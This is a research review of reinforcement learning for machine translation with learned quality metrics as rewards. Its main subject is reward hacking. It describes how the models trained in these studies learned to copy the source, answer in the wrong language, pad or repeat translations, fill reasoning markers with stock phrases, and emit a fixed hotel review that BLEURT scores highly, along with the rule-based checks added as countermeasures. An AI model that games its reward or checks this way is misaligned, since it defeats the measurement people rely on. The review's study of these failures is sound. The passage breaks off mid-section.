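*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to groups whose scores hardly differ. In translation, these are often groups of near-identical outputs, where the metric's ranking is least reliable. Without the division, small score gaps would produce small updates. But the update would still favour the Dutch output, because it would have the only positive advantage.

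Random errors in the metric do less harm than consistent ones. If the metric sometimes ranks the wrong German translation first at random, the mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of sentences. But a bias towards one kind of output pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

### How MT-R1-Zero rewards a translation

In early 2025, researchers began training translation models with the methods behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write out its reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. *R1-T1* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned a model on worked examples of reasoning, then used rounded COMET scores as the reward. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) skipped the fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

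The training data were 13,130 sentence pairs from earlier WMT competitions, half English to Chinese and half Chinese to English. The model generated eight outputs for each source sentence. Its instructions were to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and the translation between another. Training used no KL penalty and took about 13 hours on four processors.

The reward has two parts. A format rule first checks whether the markers are in place. If they are not, the total reward is −3 and the metric isn't used. If they are, the reward is 1 plus a metric score. Feng and colleagues tried three versions of that score:

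- BLEU, scaled to run from 0 to 1
- the XL version of COMETKiwi
- the sum of the two

The large penalty makes the model learn the format first. Suppose seven outputs each receive a reward of about 1.7 and the eighth is missing a marker and receives −3. The malformed output has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have about +0.38. A difference of 0.10 in metric score between two well-formed outputs changes their advantages by only about 0.06. Once all eight outputs have the right format, the 1 point they each receive cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the metric alone determines which outputs to reinforce.

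The table shows English–Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model on the WMT 2024 test set.

| Model | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU reward | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi reward | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| mixed reward | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 41.13 | 69.01 | 75.43 |

Each single-metric reward raised its own metric by almost nine points. Training on BLEU barely changed the other two scores, and training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by eight points. The model trained on the mixed reward kept about 70% of the COMETKiwi gain and scored slightly higher on BLEU than the model trained on BLEU alone.

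Feng and colleagues emphasise that the mixed model matched GPT-4o. That version of GPT-4o is now long out of date, and the comparison favours their model because two of the three metrics were also used as its reward. On the third, xCOMET, which was not part of the reward but comes from the same developers as COMETKiwi, the mixed model was still about a point ahead of GPT-4o.

The effects were smaller in the other direction, Chinese–English. Training with the COMETKiwi reward raised COMETKiwi from 68.27 to 71.66 and lowered BLEU from 18.23 to 16.62. Training with the BLEU reward instead lowered COMETKiwi to 65.35.

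Some of the improvement carried over to other languages. This training included no Japanese, but the version trained with COMETKiwi scored 71.95 on xCOMET for English–Japanese, compared with 63.74 for Qwen's instruction-tuned model of the same size. Other researchers also found gains when they repeated the method. *PEGRL* (2026), which proposes a competing method based on post-editing, reports that MT-R1-Zero training raised xCOMET for English–Finnish by 15.5 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 11.6 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

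### Does the lower BLEU score mean worse translations?

Feng and colleagues interpret the drop in BLEU as a change of style, from literal translation to wording that departs from the reference but keeps the meaning. The xCOMET scores support this, because they were computed with the reference and still rose by almost ten points. They would probably have fallen if the model had started producing nonsense.

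Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, saw the same divergence when they trained with a COMET-type reward alone. They call it reward hacking, and they think the model produces vague paraphrases or copies words from the source because both score well. They infer this from the training curves, where BLEU drops as the reward rises. But as with the BLEURT-trained models of Shu and colleagues, a drop in BLEU doesn't show hacking by itself. Showing it would require counting copied words or vague translations.

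The size of the drop is still suspicious. The eight existing systems that Feng and colleagues tested on English–Chinese came from several companies and certainly differ in style, but all had BLEU scores between 34.9 and 41.1, far above 23. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, started at only 15.90, and the COMETKiwi reward raised its score to 24.32. So one model's BLEU score fell and the other's rose until they were nearly the same, which suggests that the reward leads to a particular way of writing that other good translators don't share.

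That way of writing could be both a style and an exploit of the reward. In *DeepTrans* (2026), Wang, Meng and Zhou trained a model to translate English literature into Chinese, with a reward that came mainly from a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, which rated each translation from 0 to 100. Halfway through training, the translations had taken on the style of classical Chinese poetry. Their COMETKiwi scores had dropped, but GPT-4o, a separate judge, still rated them above the translations from before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the style a bias of the reward model, because modern readers would find it harder to follow and it doesn't suit every book.

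The model later stopped using the classical style without any intervention, and its COMETKiwi score recovered. When the researchers replaced the 100-point scale with a 3-point one, the style became stronger instead of fading. They suspect that a coarse scale hides small improvements. GRPO makes this worse, because if all the outputs in a group get the same mark, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

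COMETKiwi scores can also fail to reflect real improvements. Over all of that training, the score on the main test set rose only from 71.49 to 71.82, but five human evaluators, who picked the best and worst of four systems' translations, clearly preferred the trained model to the one before reinforcement learning. For literary quality, the share of "best" votes minus the share of "worst" votes was −0.27 before reinforcement learning and 0.27 after it.

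MT-R1-Zero has no human ratings, so its low BLEU score does not prove that the translations got worse. The mixed reward gives a reason to suspect they did, since it achieved most of the COMETKiwi gain while also raising BLEU by almost ten points. Getting the last 2.6 points of COMETKiwi meant losing 18 points of BLEU. COMETKiwi has known errors, so those extra points are a weak reason to accept that loss.

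### Does the written reasoning help?

MT-R1-Zero combines reinforcement learning with written reasoning, so its gains could come from either. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same data: with SFT, with reinforcement learning on the translation alone, and with reinforcement learning that also required written reasoning.

| Training | COMETKiwi, English–Chinese | xCOMET, English–Chinese | COMETKiwi, English–Japanese | xCOMET, English–Japanese |
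|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.25 | 74.29 | 67.77 | 65.39 |
| RL without reasoning | 69.62 | 76.03 | 68.68 | 68.77 |
| RL with reasoning | 69.43 | 76.36 | 69.27 | 68.49 |

Both forms of reinforcement learning (RL) beat SFT and scored about the same as each other. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from RL and not from the reasoning. In their training curves, most of the improvement came before responses started to get longer, which is consistent with that conclusion.

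However, the two reinforcement learning runs in this comparison may have used different rewards. According to the text, both used COMETKiwi, but the English–Chinese and Chinese–English scores listed for the version with reasoning are identical to those of the mixed-reward model. If the run without reasoning used COMETKiwi alone, it should be compared with the COMETKiwi-trained model, which scored 72.07, and reasoning would then add about 2.5 points.

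A second test makes this unlikely. On a set of literary translations, the runs with and without reasoning scored 28.42 and 28.44 BLEU, about seven points above SFT. A COMETKiwi reward alone would probably have lowered BLEU, so both runs most likely used the mixed reward, in which case the conclusion holds.

Other studies found that reasoning helps more, at least for some models. Jungo and An (2026), in *The Price of Reasoning*, trained two Qwen3.5 models on Swiss legal texts with GRPO, turning reasoning on or off during training and use. Their reward was chrF, so COMET served as an outside check. COMET was 79.09 without reasoning in either phase and 82.05 with reasoning in both for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.66 and 82.50 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

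Reasoning also made the smaller model write over seven times as many tokens, which raised the cost of translating the test set from 7 to 24 cents. When the model was trained without reasoning but used it afterwards, it wrote more than twice as many tokens as the model trained with reasoning and scored slightly lower. Training with reasoning therefore helped mainly by teaching the model to keep its reasoning short.

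The two studies probably disagree because they started from different models. Qwen3.5 could already reason at length, whereas the Qwen2.5 base models had to learn to do so during training. But *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) tested existing reasoning models and found that reasoning brought only small, inconsistent gains in translation quality.

### Empty thinking

Some models satisfied MT-R1-Zero's format rule without reasoning. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Tower models with the same rewards, those models took longer than Qwen to learn the format and often put only a stock phrase or a few empty words between the reasoning markers. The researchers call this format hacking. Even the Qwen models sometimes wrote only one simple sentence there.

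The reason is that the rule checks only for the markers, so a useless sentence gets the same reward as a careful analysis. Once the model has learned the format, the reward encourages it to keep reasoning only if the reasoning leads to a higher-scoring translation.

Ye and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained a model without first giving it examples of reasoning. For Chinese–English, three stock sentences made up about 73% of the reasoning, most of them statements that the model would identify the key phrases and their meanings. This happened with and without a KL penalty. To prevent it, they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on about 7,000 examples of reasoning, with short reasoning for easy sentences and longer reasoning for hard ones.

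Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem through the reward. When they rewarded only the translation, their model soon stopped reasoning. They then gave a reward of zero to any output with fewer than ten tokens of reasoning, and the model wrote filler about first understanding the sentence and then expressing it in fluent Chinese. They solved this by having DeepSeek-V3 rate the reasoning as well. The resulting model also translated better by all their metrics, so reasoning may matter more for literary texts than for the news and general texts on which Feng and colleagues trained.

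Format hacking is a mild form of reward hacking because it doesn't directly harm the translation, which the metric still scores separately. But it appeared even with a rule that seems too simple to exploit. Raising the minimum length would only have made the filler longer.

### Rewarding individual words

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a 40-word translation has one serious mistake, the update doesn't single out the words that caused it. Over many samples the model may learn to avoid the mistake, because outputs with it will score lower on average than outputs without it, but this is slow, particularly for long texts.

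Because xCOMET labels errors within the sentence, it can give each word its own reward. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, tested this with PPO. A word gets 8 points if it is correct, 4 if it is part of a minor error, 2 if the error is major and 1 if it is critical. Each token receives its word's reward, and PPO computes a separate advantage for each token.

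Three models were trained, and this method was compared with PPO on a single xCOMET score per sentence. The table shows English–German results on WMT 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter Tower model.

| Training | BLEU | COMET | xCOMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.14 | 72.18 | 88.90 | 69.18 |
| sentence-level reward | 45.59 | 72.73 | 90.50 | 70.58 |
| token-level reward | 46.92 | 74.66 | 91.90 | 71.80 |

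Token-level rewards did best on every metric, including BLEU, which did not fall as it had with MT-R1-Zero's COMETKiwi reward. The improvement over sentence-level rewards was smaller for Google's Gemma 2, where COMET rose from 70.82 to 71.12.

The human ratings are mixed. For the Tower model, evaluators gave the token-level version an average of 82.6 out of 100, 2.3 points more than the sentence-level version. The lead was larger for long inputs, as one would expect if the benefit comes from locating errors. In a separate test with the smaller NLLB model, two professional translators rated 200 German translations. One gave the token-level and sentence-level versions nearly equal averages (66.9 and 66.8), and the other preferred the sentence-level version, 57.6 to 56.1. Yet on the full test set, the token-level version scored more than a point higher on COMET and more than two points higher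 on COMETKiwi.

Both translators rated the two versions trained with reinforcement learning 1.9 to 3.4 points above SFT, and rated a model trained with CPO lowest of all. Ramos and colleagues built the pairs for CPO by comparing the model's outputs with human references, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that CPO works badly when references dominate the preferred side. A better choice of pairs might have narrowed the gap, so these ratings don't establish that online training is better than training on fixed pairs.

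The benefit also depends heavily on the numbers in the reward scheme. For English–French, SFT alone scored 86.01 on COMET. The 8-4-2-1 scheme raised this to 87.17, but none of the four alternatives beat SFT. A scheme with penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points for minor, major and critical errors scored 85.97, and one that gave 25 points for a correct word and 5 for a minor error scored 82.20. Ramos and colleagues think that large jumps between reward levels make training unstable.

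Their preferred scheme could also encourage over-translation, because even a word in a critical error earns a point, so every extra word adds to the total reward. The researchers expect PPO's clipping to limit this, but they don't report output lengths.

Individual words are also hard to judge. In *MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the best reward model picked the better of two possible next tokens only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Locating errors helps only if the metric detects them. If xCOMET marks no errors in a fluent Dutch translation that should have been German, every word still receives the full 8 points.

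## What do translators learn when the metric is wrong, and why does it reward them?

The overrated Dutch translation in the GRPO example was invented, but real models have also learned to produce translations that the metric overrates. One multilingual translator, trained only on a quality-estimation reward, came to answer in the wrong language more than nine times out of ten. Others have padded their translations, and one small model wrote every translation twice.

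### Five exploits and their scores

Most of the examples come from two studies. In the earlier one, He and colleagues trained Llama 2 and NLLB on QE rewards. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX without references to train several models, including LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter translator that covers about 100 languages.

In every example in the table, the model should have translated the same English sentence into Chinese. The sentence says that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee want to make sport as safe as possible for athletes. MetricX scores are penalty points out of 25, and xCOMET scores are out of 100.

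| Exploit | Example | MetricX | xCOMET | Measured frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source copying | the sentence reworded in English | 3.08 | 99.19 | included in the figure below |
| Other off-target output | a Korean translation | 2.36 | 97.90 | 92.43% of LLaMAX outputs, including copies |
| Over-translation | a Chinese translation with an extra clause about athletes not having to worry | 2.05 | 81.06 | no count, only average lengths |
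| Under-translation | none given | – | – | no count, only average lengths |
| Self-generated reference | a Chinese translation, a label, and the same translation again | 2.91 | 89.97 | 100% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, none for larger ones |

Liu and colleagues report an xCOMET score of −99.19 for the reworded English. This is almost certainly a misprint for 99.19, because xCOMET has no negative scores.

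A Korean sentence is useless to a reader who needs Chinese, so it should get close to 25 penalty points. MetricX gave it 2.36, about half the penalty for a single major error. The reworded English scored only slightly worse, and Liu and colleagues report that repeating the source gets a perfect score.

xCOMET scored the reworded English highest and the padded Chinese lowest, while MetricX did the reverse. MetricX doesn't always score padded output best, though. For a sentence about the doorbell company Ring, it gave a reworded English version 0.66 penalty points, compared with 3.59 for a Japanese translation and 3.70 for a Chinese one full of invented details.

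Off-target outputs are often good translations into another language. MetricX gave a Portuguese translation 1.85 penalty points when the target was Spanish, a Slovak one 3.52 when it was Polish, and an Italian one 0.35 when it was German.

Over-translations tend to add something plausible. One source sentence says only that Dr Tony Moll discovered extremely drug-resistant tuberculosis in a region of South Africa. The Spanish output adds that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and requires special drugs. MetricX gave it only 3.11 penalty points, although a reader would wrongly believe that the added claims were in the original.

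These examples show that MetricX overrates bad outputs, but Liu and colleagues don't give its scores for correct translations of the same sentences. Those scores matter because training reinforces an exploit only if it scores higher than the model's other outputs. In the example from He and colleagues mentioned earlier, an early QE version of COMET gave a German translation 4.58 and the correct English one 2.84. The source is a heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. A version that went on to list five rules, such as never drinking alone, scored even higher, at 5.60.

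### Twelve settings and three collapses

To measure how common such failures are, He et al. combined three QE models, two translation models and two groups of languages. Two of the QE models are COMET models. One was trained on DA scores, and the other is the same model after further training on MQM scores. The third, UniTE, can compare a translation with the source, the reference or both, but they used only the source.

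Llama-2-7B is a general language model trained mainly on English, while NLLB-1.3B is a dedicated translation system for 200 languages. The high-resource group paired English with German and Chinese and used 2 million translation pairs for supervised fine-tuning. The low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech and used 200,000. Each model learned all four directions in its group at once.

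The table shows average BLEURT scores on the test sets. None of the rewards used BLEURT.

| Model and languages | Before RL | COMET-QE (DA) | COMET-QE (MQM) | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 39.4 |

Llama improved in all six settings. NLLB collapsed on the low-resource languages with all three rewards. On the high-resource languages, it improved with two rewards and barely changed with the third.

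The table probably makes training look safer than it was, because He and colleagues chose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its scores on separate development data. With the first reward, BLEURT fell at some point during training in three of the four settings, and in two of those it had risen first. Some of the gains therefore depend on stopping training in time, which requires a second metric to judge when to stop.

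The collapse with the first reward looks different when we separate the four directions:

| Direction | BLEURT | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 → 72.5 | 83.1 → 85.2 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 → 33.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 70.5 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 → 30.1 | 57.3 → 73.8 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

English–Ukrainian translation improved, while the other three directions failed. A chrF score of about 10 means the outputs share very few character sequences with the reference. He et al. read the outputs and found many were in the wrong language.

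The small rise in average COMET mentioned earlier came mostly from Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET rose by 16.5 points. COMET fell in two other directions, so checking each direction separately would have given some warning that the average did not. But the drops were small. For Ukrainian–Czech, COMET fell by only 2.7 points, while BLEURT fell by more than half.

The Czech–Ukrainian results also suggest why a poor translation model might learn to write in the wrong language. The starting model's translations averaged only 57.3 on COMET, while the mostly useless outputs after training averaged 73.8. If the reward has a similar bias, a fluent sentence in the wrong language will score higher than a clumsy translation in the right one.

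A weak starting model doesn't always lead to collapse, though. On the same low-resource languages, Llama started slightly below NLLB on BLEURT and gained with every reward. NLLB started at just 48.4 for Chinese–English, and the MQM-trained reward raised it to 62.3.

He et al. suspect that the language pair, the reward model and the starting model all matter. They also trained NLLB harder than Llama, for 20 rounds instead of 10 and at ten times the learning rate. Llama may have avoided collapse partly because its training changed it less.

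Llama models can fail in the same way. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), ordinary GRPO training raised the share of a Llama model's outputs that were not in Chinese, the requested language, from 14.7% to 68.7%. The failure doesn't depend on RAFT's practice of keeping only the best output either. When He and colleagues replaced it with minimum risk training, which shifts probability towards high-scoring candidates, the reward again rose while quality fell.

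### LLaMAX trained on MetricX alone

Liu and colleagues worked with far more languages. They took news sentences in 22 source languages and chose 1,016 translation directions, mostly ones in which the model was weak but had some ability, with spBLEU scores between 1 and 20. Each direction had 250 source sentences and no references. The model produced eight outputs for every sentence, MetricX-24 scored them, and GRPO updated the model.

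After this training, the share of LLaMAX outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. Average spBLEU fell from 15.73 to 1.47 for translation from seven representative languages, and from 18.81 to 3.27 for translation into them. Both teams responded by adding language and content checks to the reward.

The share of outputs in the wrong language may have been even higher than 92.43%. Liu and colleagues also computed a version of xCOMET that gives any output in the wrong language the minimum score. For translation from the seven languages, the average fell from 65.73 to 0.01. If 7.57% of those outputs had been in the right language, they would have averaged only about 0.13 out of 100, so almost all the outputs were probably in the wrong language. The xCOMET average covers only the languages that xCOMET supports, which may explain why it implies a higher share than 92.43%.

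The starting rate of 7.67% also helps explain how the model learned the exploit. If wrong-language outputs were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one. But they probably cluster in the translation directions where the model is weakest, so most groups there would contain examples for GRPO to reinforce.

Liu and colleagues mention that in some translation directions, training led the model to repeat source sentences instead of translating them. But they don't say how many of the wrong-language outputs were copies and how many were translations into a third language, so how often the model copied the source is unknown.

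Training also shortened the outputs. LLaMAX's translations averaged 83 tokens before training, about a third more than the references' average of 62, and 40 afterwards, about a third less. Rewards can therefore push length in either direction, and a safeguard that only penalises long outputs would have missed this failure.

But the drop to 40 tokens doesn't prove that the model left out content. Tokenizers usually split English and other widely used languages into fewer pieces than rarer languages, so a complete copy of an English source can be much shorter in tokens than a correct translation. When Liu and colleagues added a language check to the reward, the average length was 79 tokens, so most of the shortening seems to have come from the change of language. They didn't count omissions directly, so it is still unclear how often a QE reward leads a model to omit content.

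Average length is a poor measure of padding too. A model that pads half its translations and shortens the other half can have the same average length as the references. Even a translation of the right length can contain invented content in place of part of the source.

### The target language is missing from the input

A typical QE model receives only the source and the output, and neither shows which language the user asked for. The Portuguese sentence about tuberculosis may be an excellent translation of the English one, but the user wanted Spanish. MetricX's low penalty would be reasonable for an English–Portuguese system.

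*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes high scores for fluent output in the wrong language as a common QE pitfall. The WMT25 organisers also used a large language model as a judge, and they named the target language in its instructions for this reason.

A metric must also be able to use that information. The printed source of the Ring example ends, perhaps by accident, with an instruction to translate it from English to Chinese. MetricX gave the Japanese translation only 3.59 penalty points and the English one 0.66, even though it may have received this instruction. MetricX learned to compare texts and was not trained to follow instructions, so it may have treated the instruction as part of the text to translate.

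### Equal meanings look alike

The missing target language explains why a translation into the wrong language can score well, but a copy of the source isn't a translation at all. A copy probably scores well because of how multilingual encoders represent text. These networks turn sentences into vectors and place sentences with the same meaning close together, even across languages. A QE model needs this property to compare a source in one language with an output in another.

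In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well four multilingual encoders match sentences to their translations. For each sentence, they ranked all the candidate sentences in another language by how similar their vectors were to that sentence's vector. The best encoder had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.963 over 6,654 translation directions, where 1 would mean that the true translation always ranked first.

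COMET and MetricX use different encoders, but these show how little a sentence's language can affect its vector. If a metric rewards closeness of meaning, the best possible match for a source sentence is an exact copy, which is also as fluent as the original. The copy fails only the requirement to be in the target language, which is so obvious that the metric's developers had little reason to test it.

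### Few bad examples in the training data

Learned metrics are trained on human ratings, most of which are for translations by WMT competition systems. These systems rarely copy the source or write in the wrong language. A metric trained on few examples of these worthless outputs may not learn to give them low scores.

MetricX-24 was trained partly on synthetic bad translations so that it would penalise them, but LLaMAX still exploited it. Synthetic examples evidently don't teach a metric to penalise every kind of bad output, and a policy in training will produce kinds that the metric's developers did not think of.

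Metrics also err on more ordinary translations. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports that current metrics severely overrate flawed translations and underrate good ones. Both errors narrow the gap in score between a correct translation and an exploit. When that gap is small, slightly overrating the exploit is enough to put it ahead, and GRPO can turn even a tiny lead into a large advantage.

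Metrics probably reward over-translation because the output is in the right language, keeps most of the source's meaning, and adds a clause that fits the topic. To penalise it, a metric has to detect that part of the output corresponds to nothing in the source, which is harder than detecting whether the two sentences are about the same thing.

### Rare languages make the problem worse

A metric may also give low scores to correct translations in languages it handles badly. Ibrahim and colleagues used nine QE models to score professional translations from FLORES-200 in 41,412 directions. They put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, on which a reliable metric should score these translations close to 1.

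MetricX averaged 0.62, COMETKiwi 0.33 and xCOMET 0.32. Scores were higher for target languages that the documentation listed as supported by the model. MetricX's average corresponds to about 9.4 penalty points, or almost two major errors per professionally translated sentence.

In Liu and colleagues' examples, MetricX penalized translations into the wrong language by 0.35 to 3.59 points. A policy asked for a language that the metric handles badly could therefore gain several points by switching to one that it handles well, even if its original translation was perfect. This fits the case of LLaMAX, which collapsed in training directions where it was already weak.

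The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of scores come from different languages. The examples are in widely used languages, while the average of 9.4 includes many that MetricX doesn't officially support. Liu and colleagues excluded unsupported target languages from training, and LLaMAX still collapsed. A direct test would score a correct and an off-target translation of the same sentences in each direction.

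The benchmark could also lower the scores a little. FLORES translators all worked from English, so the two sides of a Swahili–Ukrainian pair may differ slightly even if both are excellent translations. But these differences could hardly lower the scores by the equivalent of two major errors per sentence.

### A translation that looks like its own reference

The self-generated reference exploits the format of the metric's input. MetricX-24 and xCOMET are hybrid metrics, which can score a translation with or without a reference. They were trained on inputs that joined the source, the translation and, where available, the reference into a single text.

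In the example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote a Chinese translation, then "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again. This output received a high score. The researchers think the metric treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly.

The translation was poor. It never mentioned gymnastics and turned the two organisations into a general sports association and a sports regulator. MetricX still gave it only 2.91 penalty points.

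Liu and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because they don't report how the same translation scored without the repetition. If they are right, a metric such as COMETKiwi, which has no reference mode, should resist this exploit. A fair test would score single and repeated copies of a translation using metrics with and without a reference mode.

In a preliminary experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct used the exploit in every output. Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX never used it. Small language models are prone to repeating themselves, so training may have had more examples to reinforce. But the larger models also had an easier exploit, which was to translate into the wrong language, because LLaMAX could already translate into many languages.

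### Does a reference prevent hacking?

The evidence is mixed on whether comparing outputs with a reference prevents these exploits. It should make all of them harder, because a reference is a correct translation in the right language, but the most striking failure happened with a metric that scored outputs against the reference alone.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained conventional translation models on six metrics, one at a time. They used minimum risk training with 12 candidates per source and tested translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. For English–German, the model trained on BLEURT began to produce a German hotel review regardless of the source. The review praised the location in clumsy, repetitive German and called the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a garbled word that means roughly "help-helpful".

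Two versions of this review, differing only in one capital letter, made up 689 and 386 of the 3,003 test outputs, together more than a third. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. During training, the BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative.

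BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities to rate a translation, had a similar weakness. For German–English, the most common output after training on it was "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict, which probably explains the high score.

The hotel review seems to have two causes. The English–German training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model was already likely to produce such sentences. BLEURT then gave them high scores, perhaps because its own training data had a similar bias. As with LLaMAX, training made an existing tendency dominant.

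The severe breakdowns occurred in translation from English. For translation into English, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT in all three language pairs. This agrees with the earlier study by Shu and colleagues, who trained models on BLEURT to translate into English and saw no collapse into nonsense.

Training on COMET or on UniTE with a reference went much better. For English–German, training on COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and BLEURT by 2%, but lowered BLEU by 15%. Training on UniTE lowered BLEU by 32% with only the reference and by 39% with the source as well, but BLEURT hardly changed. Yan and colleagues think that these models learned to paraphrase the reference, and they consider COMET and UniTE more robust.

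However, this test gave the models little chance to answer in the wrong language. Each was a small model trained on a single language pair, so it had never learned a third language, whereas a large language model can write in dozens. The good results show that COMET resists universal translations, but they provide little evidence about off-target output.

The scores from He and colleagues suggest that COMET is bad at detecting translations in the wrong language, even when it has a reference. When they evaluated the collapsed NLLB model on Czech–Ukrainian, COMET scored its off-target outputs much higher than the original translations. They suspect that COMET and the QE version used as the reward are similar enough to share this flaw. COMET was only the evaluator here, but using it as the reward would have encouraged the same outputs.

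BLEURT, by contrast, gave those outputs low scores. Its scores therefore revealed COMET's failure in the study by He and colleagues, just as COMET scores revealed BLEURT's failure in the study by Yan and colleagues. Whether a learned metric with a reference penalises output in the wrong language depends on the metric. Yan and colleagues also found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tend to agree, notably COMET and UniTE, which share the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa. Such metrics are therefore poor checks on each other.

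The closest comparison of the same metric with and without references comes from studies that used UniTE. Yan and colleagues trained models on UniTE with a reference and saw no collapse, but training NLLB on UniTE with only the source lowered its BLEURT score on low-resource languages from 59.4 to 39.4. The studies used different models, languages and training methods, so the reference may not explain the different results. No experiment covered here trains one multilingual model on the same metric with and without references and counts the exploits.

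Agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a metric will work well as a reward. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* found that quality-estimation metrics correlate with human ratings almost as well as reference-based metrics do, but those correlations come from ordinary translations, and reinforcement learning pushes the translator toward unusual ones.

A reference provides a second check on meaning. When Gain and colleagues replaced the correct reference with an unrelated sentence, the COMET score fell by roughly half. A hotel review given as the translation of a news sentence should therefore score badly on COMET. A reference may also help reveal added or missing content. It is less useful for catching a faithful translation into the wrong language, because the meaning still matches.

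Liu and colleagues evaluated their models with xCOMET, MetricX and Gemini, and gave all three the reference translations. They still assigned the minimum score to any output in the wrong language, because they didn't trust the metrics to score it that low.

Metrics that count shared text are much harder to exploit in this way, because a Korean sentence shares almost no words or characters with a Chinese reference. That is why chrF fell to about 10 in the directions where NLLB collapsed. But rewards based on shared text need references, and Liu and colleagues chose QE because good references are scarce for low-resource languages. This protection is therefore hardest to get for the languages where the metrics and translators are both weakest.

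## How well do language checks, length limits and alignment scores work?

He et al. and Liu et al. both tried to stop these exploits by adding rules to the reward. The rules override the metric's score when they detect a few obvious kinds of bad output, such as text in the wrong language or of an implausible length. These rules reversed the worst collapses, but they do less against errors that leave the language and length unchanged. They also depend on language identifiers, which are unreliable for rare languages and languages with close relatives.

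### Excluding bad candidates in RAFT+

He and colleagues call their version RAFT+. A candidate translation *y* of a source *x* fails if its length ratio |*y*|/|*x*| lies outside an interval [L, U], or if a language identifier says it is not in the target language. For these candidates the reward becomes

r⁺(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − P

with P set to infinity. RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring candidate, so an infinite penalty simply removes the output from the competition. In the example about Red Label whisky, the length limit would exclude the version with five invented rules, and the language check would exclude the German one. The correct heading would then win, although the metric had scored it lowest.

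The researchers set L and U by measuring length ratios in the translation pairs used for supervised fine-tuning and keeping the most common half for each language pair. These limits are strict, since about half of the training translations would fail them. RAFT+ can reject good translations and still work because it needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight.

The table shows how much the rules changed average BLEURT compared with plain RAFT.

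| Model and languages | COMET-QE (DA) | COMET-QE (MQM) | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, high-resource | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Llama, low-resource | −0.1 | +3.3 | +0.4 |
| NLLB, high-resource | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| NLLB, low-resource | +24.5 | +13.7 | +26.4 |

The large gains are all in the settings that had collapsed. With the first reward, low-resource NLLB had fallen from 59.4 to 41.4, but with the rules it reached 65.9. The other two rewards gave similar scores of 65.6 and 65.8. So the QE models could distinguish better translations from worse ones in these languages once the rules had removed the outputs they overrated most.

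COMET scores again did not reflect much of this. For Czech–Ukrainian, BLEURT rose from 30.1 without the rules to 55.1 with them, while COMET fell from 73.8 to 72.0.

He et al. didn't test the two rules separately. The collapsed model had often answered in the wrong language, so the language check probably accounted for most of the recovery.

The rules changed scores little when the model had not collapsed. Low-resource Llama scored 69.6 without them and 69.5 with them. For high-resource NLLB with the UniTE reward, BLEURT was 61.2 before training, 61.0 after plain RAFT and 60.5 after RAFT+. The researchers suspect that this model had learned errors unrelated to language or length.

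The rules may also slightly reduce translation quality. In all six high-resource comparisons, English–Chinese BLEURT was 0.1 to 1.0 points lower with the rules than without them. The narrow length interval may have excluded some of the best Chinese translations, though differences this small could have other causes.

### A gate and an alignment score in WALAR

An infinite penalty doesn't work in GRPO, which computes an average over all outputs. Liu and colleagues therefore used a finite one in their method, WALAR. They also replaced the length limit with a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match:

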